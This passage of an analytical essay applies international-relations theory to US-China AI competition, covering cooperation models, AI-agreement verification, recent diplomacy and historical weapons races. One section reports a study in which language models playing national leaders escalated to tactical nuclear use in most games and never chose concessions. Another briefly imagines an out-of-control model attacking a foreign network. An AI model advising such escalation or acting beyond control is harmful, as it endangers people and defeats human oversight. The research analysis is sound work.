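If China and the United States react to each other's AI efforts, each can also offer to hold back on condition that the other does. Institutionalists, who became a leading school of international relations in the 1980s, think states often cooperate this way. They accept that no authority stands above states and that states follow their own interests. But states deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that cheats today may lose the benefits of cooperation tomorrow, and states can create institutions that make cheating easier to detect.

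The American political scientist Robert Axelrod supplied much of the theory in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He held a tournament in which computer programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. The winner, Tit for Tat, was also the shortest program. It cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's previous move. It also won a second tournament, although the entrants had seen the results of the first.

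Axelrod also found cooperation between enemies. On quiet parts of the Western Front in the First World War, British and German units that faced each other for weeks often disobeyed orders and avoided shooting to kill. Each side could retaliate if the other broke the truce. The truces broke down when headquarters ordered raids on enemy trenches. Soldiers could not fake these raids because their commanders wanted prisoners or bodies as proof.

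Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, argued that cooperation among states depends on the payoffs, the number of players, and the "shadow of the future", meaning how much the players expect and value further dealings with one another.

### When cooperation can last

In each round of a prisoner's dilemma, a state gets *T* if it defects while the other cooperates, *R* if both cooperate and *P* if both defect. It gets *S*, the worst result, if it cooperates while the other defects. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is what a point in the next round is worth today. Suppose each state cooperates until the other defects, and then defects in every later round.

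If both keep cooperating, each gets

*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − δ).

A state that defects now gets *T* once and *P* in every later round:

*T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good as defection if the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives *R* ≥ *T*(1 − δ) + δ*P*, and therefore

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

Axelrod used payoffs of *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0. For cooperation to hold, the discount factor must then be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14.

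Meeting the condition makes lasting cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two states that always defect also have no reason to change, because whichever cooperated first would get the worst payoff. Even when both states are keeping a bargain, one may wrongly conclude that the other has cheated, and its retaliation can destroy the bargain.

### If one side could win outright

The calculation assumes that the game continues. Suppose instead that each round has an even chance of ending the game because one side wins outright. A point in the next round is worth 0.9 only if there is a next round, so the effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. Cooperation is then worth about 5.5 and defection about 5.8, so each state does better to defect.

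This version leaves out the prize for winning, which matters only if cheating affects who wins, as it probably would in an AI race. Suppose the chance that somebody wins is 10 per cent a round, and that cheating raises a state's share of that chance from 50 to 70 per cent until the other side responds. The effective discount factor is 0.81, well above the threshold. Yet cheating becomes the better choice if victory is worth more than about 326 points, because the extra 2 per cent chance of winning is then worth more than the cooperation the cheater would lose.

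A decisive lead undermines cooperation because it could end the game and because it makes victory more valuable. Both effects depend on what officials believe. If American and Chinese leaders think somebody is about to win permanently, they will put little trust in promises about later rounds, even if no such victory is possible. Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result in their one-shot model, where a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller.

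Oye advised states to lengthen the shadow of the future by dividing a bargain into small steps. A state that cheats on one step of ten gains little and loses the benefits of the other nine. Two governments could agree to limit the largest AI training runs for three months, then renew the limit if both complied. This would not help if officials feared that a single hidden breakthrough could decide the race within those three months.

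### What institutions add

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane asked whether the cooperation that the United States had organised after 1945 could outlast American dominance. He compared states with companies that miss a profitable deal because it costs too much to negotiate or because neither can check the other's word. International regimes, his term for the rules and procedures that states agree on in some area, can reduce both problems. Even without the power to coerce anyone, they can define what counts as cheating, collect information and put a government's reputation at risk if it cheats.

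One of Keohane's cases was the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded in 1974. During the Iranian revolution in 1979, its members still bid against one another for oil, and prices more than doubled. When Iraq attacked Iran in 1980, the agency encouraged members to draw on their stocks and avoid panic buying, and there was no comparable scramble. He gave the agency some of the credit. But stocks were also much fuller in 1980, so it is hard to say how much difference the agency made.

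Axelrod and Keohane combined their arguments in a 1985 article, *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*. They argued that reciprocity works only if states can identify cheaters, retaliate against them specifically, and have enough reason to do so despite the harm to themselves. When many states are involved, each may leave the punishment to others.

### Realist objections

The political scientist Joseph Grieco replied in 1988 that cheating was only half the problem. A state may also refuse an honest bargain because its partner would gain more from it and could later use the extra strength against it. Waltz had written in 1979 that insecure states have to ask "Who will gain more?" Grieco expressed the idea as

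*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

where *V* is a state's own gain, *W* is its partner's, and *k* measures how much the state worries about the gap. Suppose an AI agreement would be worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China. If *k* is 0.5, the agreement is still worth 2 to Washington, which should sign it. If *k* is 2, it is worth −1, and Washington should refuse even if inspectors could guarantee that China would comply. Better terms might solve the problem where better inspection could not. If China gave up one point to the United States, each would gain 4 and the gap would disappear.

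Duncan Snidal answered in 1991 that worries about relative gains weaken quickly as the number of states grows. If state A gains 3 from a deal and state B gains 4, A loses a little ground to B but gains ground on every state outside the deal. Robert Powell argued in the same year that the worry depends on whether force is a practical option. A rival's extra strength matters if the rival could gain by attacking, and much less if war would ruin both states.

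These are good replies for most trade agreements, but AI may be close to the worst case for both. Only two countries lead in AI, so each has few others to gain on. A decisive AI system might also let one country defeat a rival with few losses. By Powell's argument, this second problem depends on whether nuclear deterrence would survive. If it would, as Fearon expects, Washington and Beijing can worry less about which of them gains more.

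Fearon raised a different objection in 1998. Before states can enforce an agreement they have to choose one, and a long shadow of the future makes that harder, because the terms will last. Suppose two states prefer different agreements, each of which would give 4 points a round to the state that prefers it and 2 to the other, and both get 1 in any round without an agreement. With a discount factor of 0.5, holding out for another round is worthwhile only if the rival is at least 50 per cent likely to give way, but with a discount factor of 0.9 a 6 per cent chance is enough.

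AI gives the United States and China reason to hold out for better terms. A permanent freeze would preserve the American lead, so China would want access to better chips in return, and the United States would hesitate to give up an advantage permanently. Short agreements are easier to reach because less depends on their terms, but they are also easier to abandon. The parties can lower that risk by agreeing in advance how to renew them.

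Waltz remarked that the shadow of the future can cause war as well as cooperation, since a government that cares about the distant future has more reason to start a preventive war. Axelrod's model leaves this out because its payoffs are the same in every round, so nobody grows stronger by cooperating. Institutionalists can answer that an agreement to keep the balance of power steady would remove the motive for such an attack, but both sides would need to be able to measure that balance.

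### Bull and international society

The English School, a group of scholars who worked mainly in Britain, gives another account of order under anarchy. In its best-known book, *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Hedley Bull distinguished an international system, in which states have enough contact to affect one another's decisions, from an international society, in which they also recognise common interests, consider themselves bound by common rules and take part in common institutions. For example, European states and the Ottoman Empire fought, traded and made alliances for centuries before the European powers formally admitted the empire to their legal order in 1856.

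Bull used "institutions" to mean established practices more than organisations such as the United Nations. He named five: the balance of power, international law, diplomacy, war and the great powers. He included war because he thought it could support order, as when states used it to enforce law or to stop any one of them from dominating the rest. Great powers support order when they manage their relations with one another and use their influence over weaker states to keep the peace, though they often do neither.

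In Keohane's account, states keep rules because doing so benefits them over time. Bull agreed that rules serve interests, but he thought members of a society also feel some obligation to obey them and that belonging to it affects what they want. Bull also used a historical method and was sceptical of the mathematical models that Axelrod and Oye used.

Bull and Wendt both thought states could share rules under anarchy. Wendt wanted a general theory of how states come to see one another as enemies, rivals or friends. Bull described the practices by which states have kept some order while remaining rivals. On his account, the United States and the Soviet Union shared some rules even during the Cold War, and the United States and China could do the same.

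It is hard to tell whether states obey a rule from obligation or convenience. Bull observed that governments that break a rule usually claim an exception or deny the breach instead of rejecting the rule. This is weak evidence of obligation, because excuses are easy to make, but it suggests that governments expect others to take the rule seriously. Even a government that cares only about its own interests benefits when everyone expects a rule to be followed, because it can more easily predict what others will do.

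### What an AI agreement would need

An agreement to slow AI development would need information about who has the necessary chips, some way to check what those chips are doing, and a penalty for cheating. How quickly inspectors must discover cheating depends on how soon someone might win. If a cheat goes unnoticed for *n* rounds, it collects *T* in each of them, and the condition for cooperation becomes δⁿ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). With Axelrod's payoffs, a round of three months and a discount factor of 0.9, the limits are:

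| Chance each quarter that one side wins outright | Effective discount factor | Longest tolerable delay in detecting cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 18 months |
| 10% | 0.81 | 9 months |
| 30% | 0.63 | 3 months |
| 50% | 0.45 | Cooperation fails even at 3 months |

Inspections fast enough for an ordinary arms agreement could therefore be too slow for an AI agreement between two governments that each expect a decisive breakthrough.

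Penalties are difficult too. The obvious punishment is to resume the race, but if racing might lead to loss of control, this also endangers the punishing state. A threat to withhold chips is safer and easier to apply in stages, but works only if the other side wants the chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s as it tried to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China succeeds, the United States will be less able to reward or punish it with chips.

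### What inspectors could check

Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that software and data are easy to copy, share or steal. Computing power is easier to control because chip production depends on a few suppliers. Most proposals for verification therefore start with counting chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protection programmes. Baker and his colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with substantial redundancy, so the system would still work if one method failed. But engineers still have to build some of the devices and test them against determined attempts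 to cheat.

A second report from that year, *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, assumes that states would try to cheat and to steal secrets through inspections. It still finds that many agreements look verifiable without speculative advances in technology.

Inspectors could check a declared training run by rerunning randomly chosen parts of it and comparing the results with the developer's records. If 1 per cent of the records are false, 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). On-site monitoring equipment could do this without sending the model abroad. The method works only for chips that inspectors know about, so they would also need sales records, satellite images and data on electricity use to look for hidden ones.

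Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that shows how strict such limits might be. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, an Nvidia model from 2022. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, sixteen of them would need about five years to reach the training limit, while a hidden cluster of 10,000 would need about three days.

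More efficient training methods would make the limit less effective. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. After two years at that rate, sixteen H100s could do in about seven months what had once taken five years. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research into such methods, which is much harder to inspect than a data centre because a few people can do much of it with little equipment.

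Emery-Xu and colleagues were less hopeful in 2024, warning that some problems of verifying advanced AI may have no technical solution and that great powers have never accepted inspections as intrusive as those the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out in smaller states. Secrecy is also a greater problem for cyberweapons than for bombs, because a cyberweapon loses most of its value once the other side has seen how it works, while shells are just as useful after an inspector has counted them.

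The disagreement is partly about what to verify. The 2025 reports are most convincing about large training runs, which need many chips and a lot of power. Emery-Xu and colleagues are more convincing about military uses, where a finished model can run on far fewer chips in a secret facility. A limit on training is therefore a more realistic aim than a ban on particular weapons, but even that limit is not ready. In May 2026, Roussel and colleagues still listed the lack of verification mechanisms as a practical obstacle to a moratorium.

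### International bodies

No international body has the power to inspect AI developers. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel can give governments a common account of the evidence, which is one of the things Keohane expected institutions to provide. But both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can impose rules.

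An international network of government AI safety institutes, founded in 2024, has more technical expertise. Its members compare methods of testing models. China was not a founding member, and in July 2025 it proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The rival projects fit a common realist criticism that strong states shape institutions to suit themselves and ignore the ones that don't suit them.

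American officials have been hostile to global AI rules. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. The position had changed little by 19 November 2026, when Trump again warned against regulation at a meeting with Xi in Shenzhen (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

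### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have made more progress with each other than through international bodies. Their officials first met formally to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the economic officials preparing Xi's visit to Washington discussed a communication channel for AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Institutionalists would see an advantage in having the same officials handle trade and AI, since each side could offer concessions on one in exchange for progress on the other. But a dispute over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks.

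At the end of that visit, both governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety...* (2026).

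Bessent gave more detail on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods of testing models and the channel to send direct alerts about serious incidents. A week later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

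A channel for alerts could keep states in a repeated game from mistaking an accident for a hostile act. If an American model got out of control and attacked a Chinese network, a prompt warning might keep Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate. A government can send such a warning without revealing much or giving up any capability. But a hostile government could send a false one to cover a deliberate attack, so the channel would work better if the two sides agreed beforehand what evidence an alert should include.

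After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. However, Bessent referred both to "any military decisions" and to "major military actions", and the second phrase could exclude most of an army's daily decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi calls for keeping AI under human control but does not mention military decisions.

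Without a clear definition or inspections, this is not yet the kind of agreement that Axelrod and Keohane thought reciprocity could enforce. It is closer to a rule of Bull's international society, which states may come to expect one another to follow before anyone can verify compliance. Their later conduct will be better evidence of whether they accept the rule than the announcement was. If one side deploys a weapon that chooses its own targets, the other can at least demand an explanation, and a government that feels it has to give one is taking the rule seriously.

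Neither government has agreed to slow the development of more capable models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said afterwards that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have tariffs to settle.

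## Past weapons programs and simulated crises as tests of structure

The talks between Washington and Beijing are too recent to show which theory of anarchy is right about AI. Older technologies also started races, or failed to start them, and many of the records are now open. They offer a rough test, because the theories differ on when a state should build a powerful new technology and when it should leave it alone:

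| Theory | A state should build it if | A state should hold back if |
|---|---|---|
| Structural realism | A rival could gain power by having it first | It would not change the balance of power |
| Constructivism | It sees the rival as an enemy | It sees the rival as a friend, or the technology as illegitimate |
| Neoclassical realism | Its leaders see a threat and can win support at home | Its leaders see no threat, or opponents at home block them |
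| Institutionalism | It cannot tell whether its rivals are cheating | It can detect cheating and expects to deal with its rivals again |

Waltz denied that his theory could explain a single government's decision, so four cases cannot refute him, but they can test the stronger claim that a state facing a rival has no choice. In two, the United States hurried to beat a rival that was not racing, and in the other two it stopped while its rivals continued.

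### The atomic bomb after the German threat

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt approved an American program in October 1941. In its peak year the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of national output, according to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay about races that began by mistake. Robert Furman, the project's head of foreign intelligence, said the project was "built on fear" of an enemy bomb, in words quoted by the Nuclear Museum. The fear was reasonable, because German physicists had started work on uranium two years before the Americans, as HistoryNet recounts.

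In 1942, however, German leaders decided against a full-scale program because they expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials for other weapons. The Allies learned this only late in the war. In November 1944, an American intelligence team called Alsos found German research papers in Strasbourg. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the team's head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that month that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time.

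The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Americans tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

Fear of Germany explains why the project began, but not why it continued to the end. Preston (2017) notes that the Allies were uncertain about the German program until shortly before Germany surrendered. That uncertainty could explain why work continued in the winter of 1944, but not why it continued the following summer. Personal motives played some part. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat says that colleagues most often told him they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

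Outside pressure probably explains more. The United States was still fighting Japan and could expect to face a powerful Soviet Union afterwards, and its leaders had considered both early on. American planners discussed the Japanese fleet as a target in May 1943, but the chemist Glenn Seaborg, quoted in IEER's *Always the Target*, still thought in 1944 that the target would be Germany. Rotblat remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

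The best rival explanation is momentum, since an organisation that has spent about two billion dollars seldom closes itself down. But momentum should have kept production high after the war, and the United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and thirteen in mid-1947. The number rose quickly only as the Cold War set in. Reactor problems also slowed production, so this evidence is only suggestive.

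Soviet behaviour also fits the structural explanation. Stalin had kept a small atomic program during the war. After Hiroshima he made it a top priority. Using information from spies, his scientists built a bomb and tested it in August 1949. A poorer country with a very different government had copied its strongest rival, as Waltz would expect.

### The missile gap

The American fear of falling behind in missiles had much weaker grounds. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In November a panel of experts gave President Eisenhower the Gaither Report, which warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. *Are you really in a race?* recounts that by the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred missiles by 1961 at the latest,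 and thousands later in the decade.

In September 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, recalled that the evidence showed only four missiles.

Perceptions and domestic politics explain most of the American response. Eisenhower had seen photographs from spy planes, doubted there was a gap, and resisted much of the spending the panel wanted. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, sped up missile production early in 1961, and kept building after the estimate fell. His government eventually settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because it did not think Congress would accept fewer.

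The Americans had made the same mistake in the mid-1950s, when they expected the Soviet Union to build hundreds of one type of long-range bomber. It built only 93. One such error could be bad luck, but two in a row suggest that the Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, was too ready to believe high figures.

A structural realist could answer that the Americans had to prepare for the worst because nobody could make the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, open his missile bases to inspection. But Eisenhower faced the same uncertainty and prepared for less. The structural explanation does better over a longer period. After the Cuban crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union built missiles in large numbers and overtook the United States around 1970.

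*Are you really in a race?* suggests that the false alarm brought intercontinental missiles forward by about five years. This is probably an overestimate, because Eisenhower had already given them the highest national priority in 1955. The alarm more likely affected how many missiles the United States built.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered officials to plan the disposal of American stocks. No treaty required this, and the Soviet Union had made no similar promise. Both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but does not provide for routine inspections.

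The Soviet government then expanded its program, which at its height employed tens of thousands of people. From the mid-1970s an organisation called Biopreparat hid much of the work inside civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Russia admitted the program only in 1992.

Two superpowers with the same technology, under the same anarchy, made opposite choices. The main reasons lie inside the two states. Nixon faced criticism at home over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and the deaths of thousands of sheep near an army test site in Utah in 1968. In Moscow, the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov helped persuade the leadership that genetic engineering would produce new weapons, and the program brought money to a field that Stalin had nearly destroyed.

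Beliefs mattered too. The Soviet leaders thought the Americans were ahead and assumed that they would cheat. American intelligence may have encouraged these suspicions. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff wrote in 2000 that it had fed Moscow false hints of a secret program. Without inspections, neither side had a good way to check whether the other was complying, and institutionalists would expect such an agreement to fail.

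The best rival explanation is that Nixon gave up very little. Germ weapons were slow and unreliable in battle, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. His advisers also worried that poor countries could make germ weapons cheaply, so a ban would protect the American lead. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." This explains the American decision well, but it doesn't explain why the Soviet Union, which also had thousands of nuclear weapons, kept developing germ weapons.

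### The supersonic airliner

In November 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner. Kennedy announced an American rival the following June. A Soviet rival, the Tupolev Tu-144, first flew on 31 December 1968, and Concorde followed in March 1969. Boeing had not finished a prototype of the American plane when Congress cut off funding in March 1971.

Supporters of the Boeing aircraft warned that the United States would lose jobs and its leadership in aviation. Opponents, led in the Senate by William Proxmire, objected to the cost, the sonic booms and possible damage to the atmosphere. The Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding, so three senators could have reversed the result by changing sides.

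A vote that close is good evidence that domestic politics decided the matter. Domestic politics might have stopped Britain's airliner too. The new government wanted to abandon it in 1964, but Britain kept building because its treaty with France had no exit clause.

Realists can fairly object that an airliner threatens nobody's survival, so their theory never predicted a race. We can therefore learn little from the case about security competition, and more about prestige and trade. Only fourteen Concordes entered airline service, and the Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. Congress lost little by stopping, although supporters had warned of lost leadership, much as people now do about AI.

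### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can rerun a simulated crisis with a different leader, which they can't do with a historical case. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three companies have since released newer models. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

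One state had more nuclear warheads, and the other had a larger army. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had thirty options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear move had a small chance of becoming more severe by accident, and only the side that made it knew it was an accident.

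Of the seven scenarios, one tested an alliance, two set a rising power against a declining one, and the other four involved scarce minerals, fear of a first strike, a threat to the regime's survival and a standoff over territory. Those four had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear moves, including threats. Claude won eight of its twelve games against other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini won four.

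The same starting conditions could lead to very different crises, depending on who played. Payne compares three games of the alliance scenario:

| Players | Most severe action | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | Threat to strike major cities | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | Nuclear attack on a base in the enemy's homeland | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and itself | Statement that nuclear weapons were under consideration | 40 turns |

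Payne concludes that the character of the players matters more than structure. Three games are too few to establish this, because each pairing played the scenario only once and accidents added an element of chance.

Another of his results points the other way, because the same model fared differently when the situation changed. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. If its six wins had fallen at random among the twelve games, all of them would have come in deadline games only about 3 per cent of the time.

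Payne counts this against structural realism because the military balance had not changed. But writers on AI use "structure" more loosely, and in their sense a deadline is part of it. Institutionalists would also expect restraint to weaken when there are no later rounds. The deadline scenarios also described graver threats, so the deadline may not account for the whole effect.

The rules favoured escalation. The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and the first to gain enough won. The instructions for the alliance scenario warned that backing down would drive allies away, and those for the first-strike scenario said that hesitation meant annihilation. Payne treats GPT-5.2's early defeats as support for Mearsheimer's view that rivals exploit restraint, but the scoring put restrained players at a disadvantage from the start.

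The study is weak evidence about states for other reasons too. A model playing a president has no cabinet, generals or voters, and loses nothing if its cities are destroyed. It was also trained on much writing about the Cold War, so when it reasons like a nuclear strategist, it may be repeating what strategists wrote. The models differ because three companies trained them differently, and there is no reason to expect governments to differ in the same ways.

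The study is more useful as evidence about the models. If officials consulted such systems in a crisis, two governments with the same intelligence might get opposite advice. A model that had seemed cautious in tests might also recommend a nuclear strike as a deadline approached.

### People playing the AI race

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe exercises with human players. Their game, Intelligence Rising, usually had 8 to 12 players in four teams: the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each turn, which covered about two years, every team chose up to two policies and divided its research effort among projects without knowing the others' choices. A facilitator then decided what happened, sometimes by rolling dice. The 43 games took place between September 2020 and July 2024, and at least 39 included people who worked in AI or AI governance or were training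 to do so.

When research was public, the companies almost always raced. Teams often formed national blocs, and governments often reacted late. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying the most advanced AI. Few games produced agreements to slow down or to develop that AI jointly, and somebody usually broke those that were made. In almost every game, the facilitator told the team that was about to deploy the AI that it could wait because of safety concerns, but no team chose to wait.

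This last result is closest to the structural argument, because many of these players knew the dangers and still did what their position rewarded. But the designers had created that position by giving the teams victory conditions and making companies race ahead unless governments acted early. Deployment also came near the end of the game, so a team that waited might never get another turn.

Players also brought their own ideas about the countries they represented. Teams playing China were steadier than those playing the United States and at least as careful about safety. Since most players were European or American, this is better evidence of how they imagine the Chinese government than of how it would act. The records are also thin, because facilitators filled in a report for only 17 of the 43 games. The three facilitators also designed the game and co-wrote the study.

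Role-play can uncover moves that planners have overlooked, such as an attack by the losing side, but it cannot show how likely those moves are. To separate the effects of structure from those of the players, researchers would have to run one scenario many times with similar groups and change a single rule, such as whether inspectors can detect cheating, which neither study did.

### Separating the explanations

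The choice of cases heavily affects how well each theory does. *Are you really in a race?* uses the bomb and the missile gap as warnings, but it also mentions errors in the other direction. For example, the Americans expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. Someone who started from that case might conclude that governments worry too little about their rivals.

The two cases of restraint are also easy ones, because neither technology seemed likely to decide a contest between great powers. South Africa gave up something more valuable when it dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990. But Cuban troops were leaving Angola, where South African forces had fought them, and apartheid was ending, so outside pressure and domestic politics changed together.

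The four cases differ in technology, threat and decade, so comparing them cannot show how much weight each cause deserves. Comparisons within a case are more reliable because they hold more constant. Eisenhower and Kennedy responded differently to much the same Soviet threat, and Washington and Moscow made opposite choices about germ weapons. These comparisons are enough to reject the claim that rivalry leaves a government no choice. They are much weaker evidence of how much choice remains when leaders expect a technology to be decisive. The atomic bomb comes closest to that situation, and outside pressure explains it better than it explains the other three cases.
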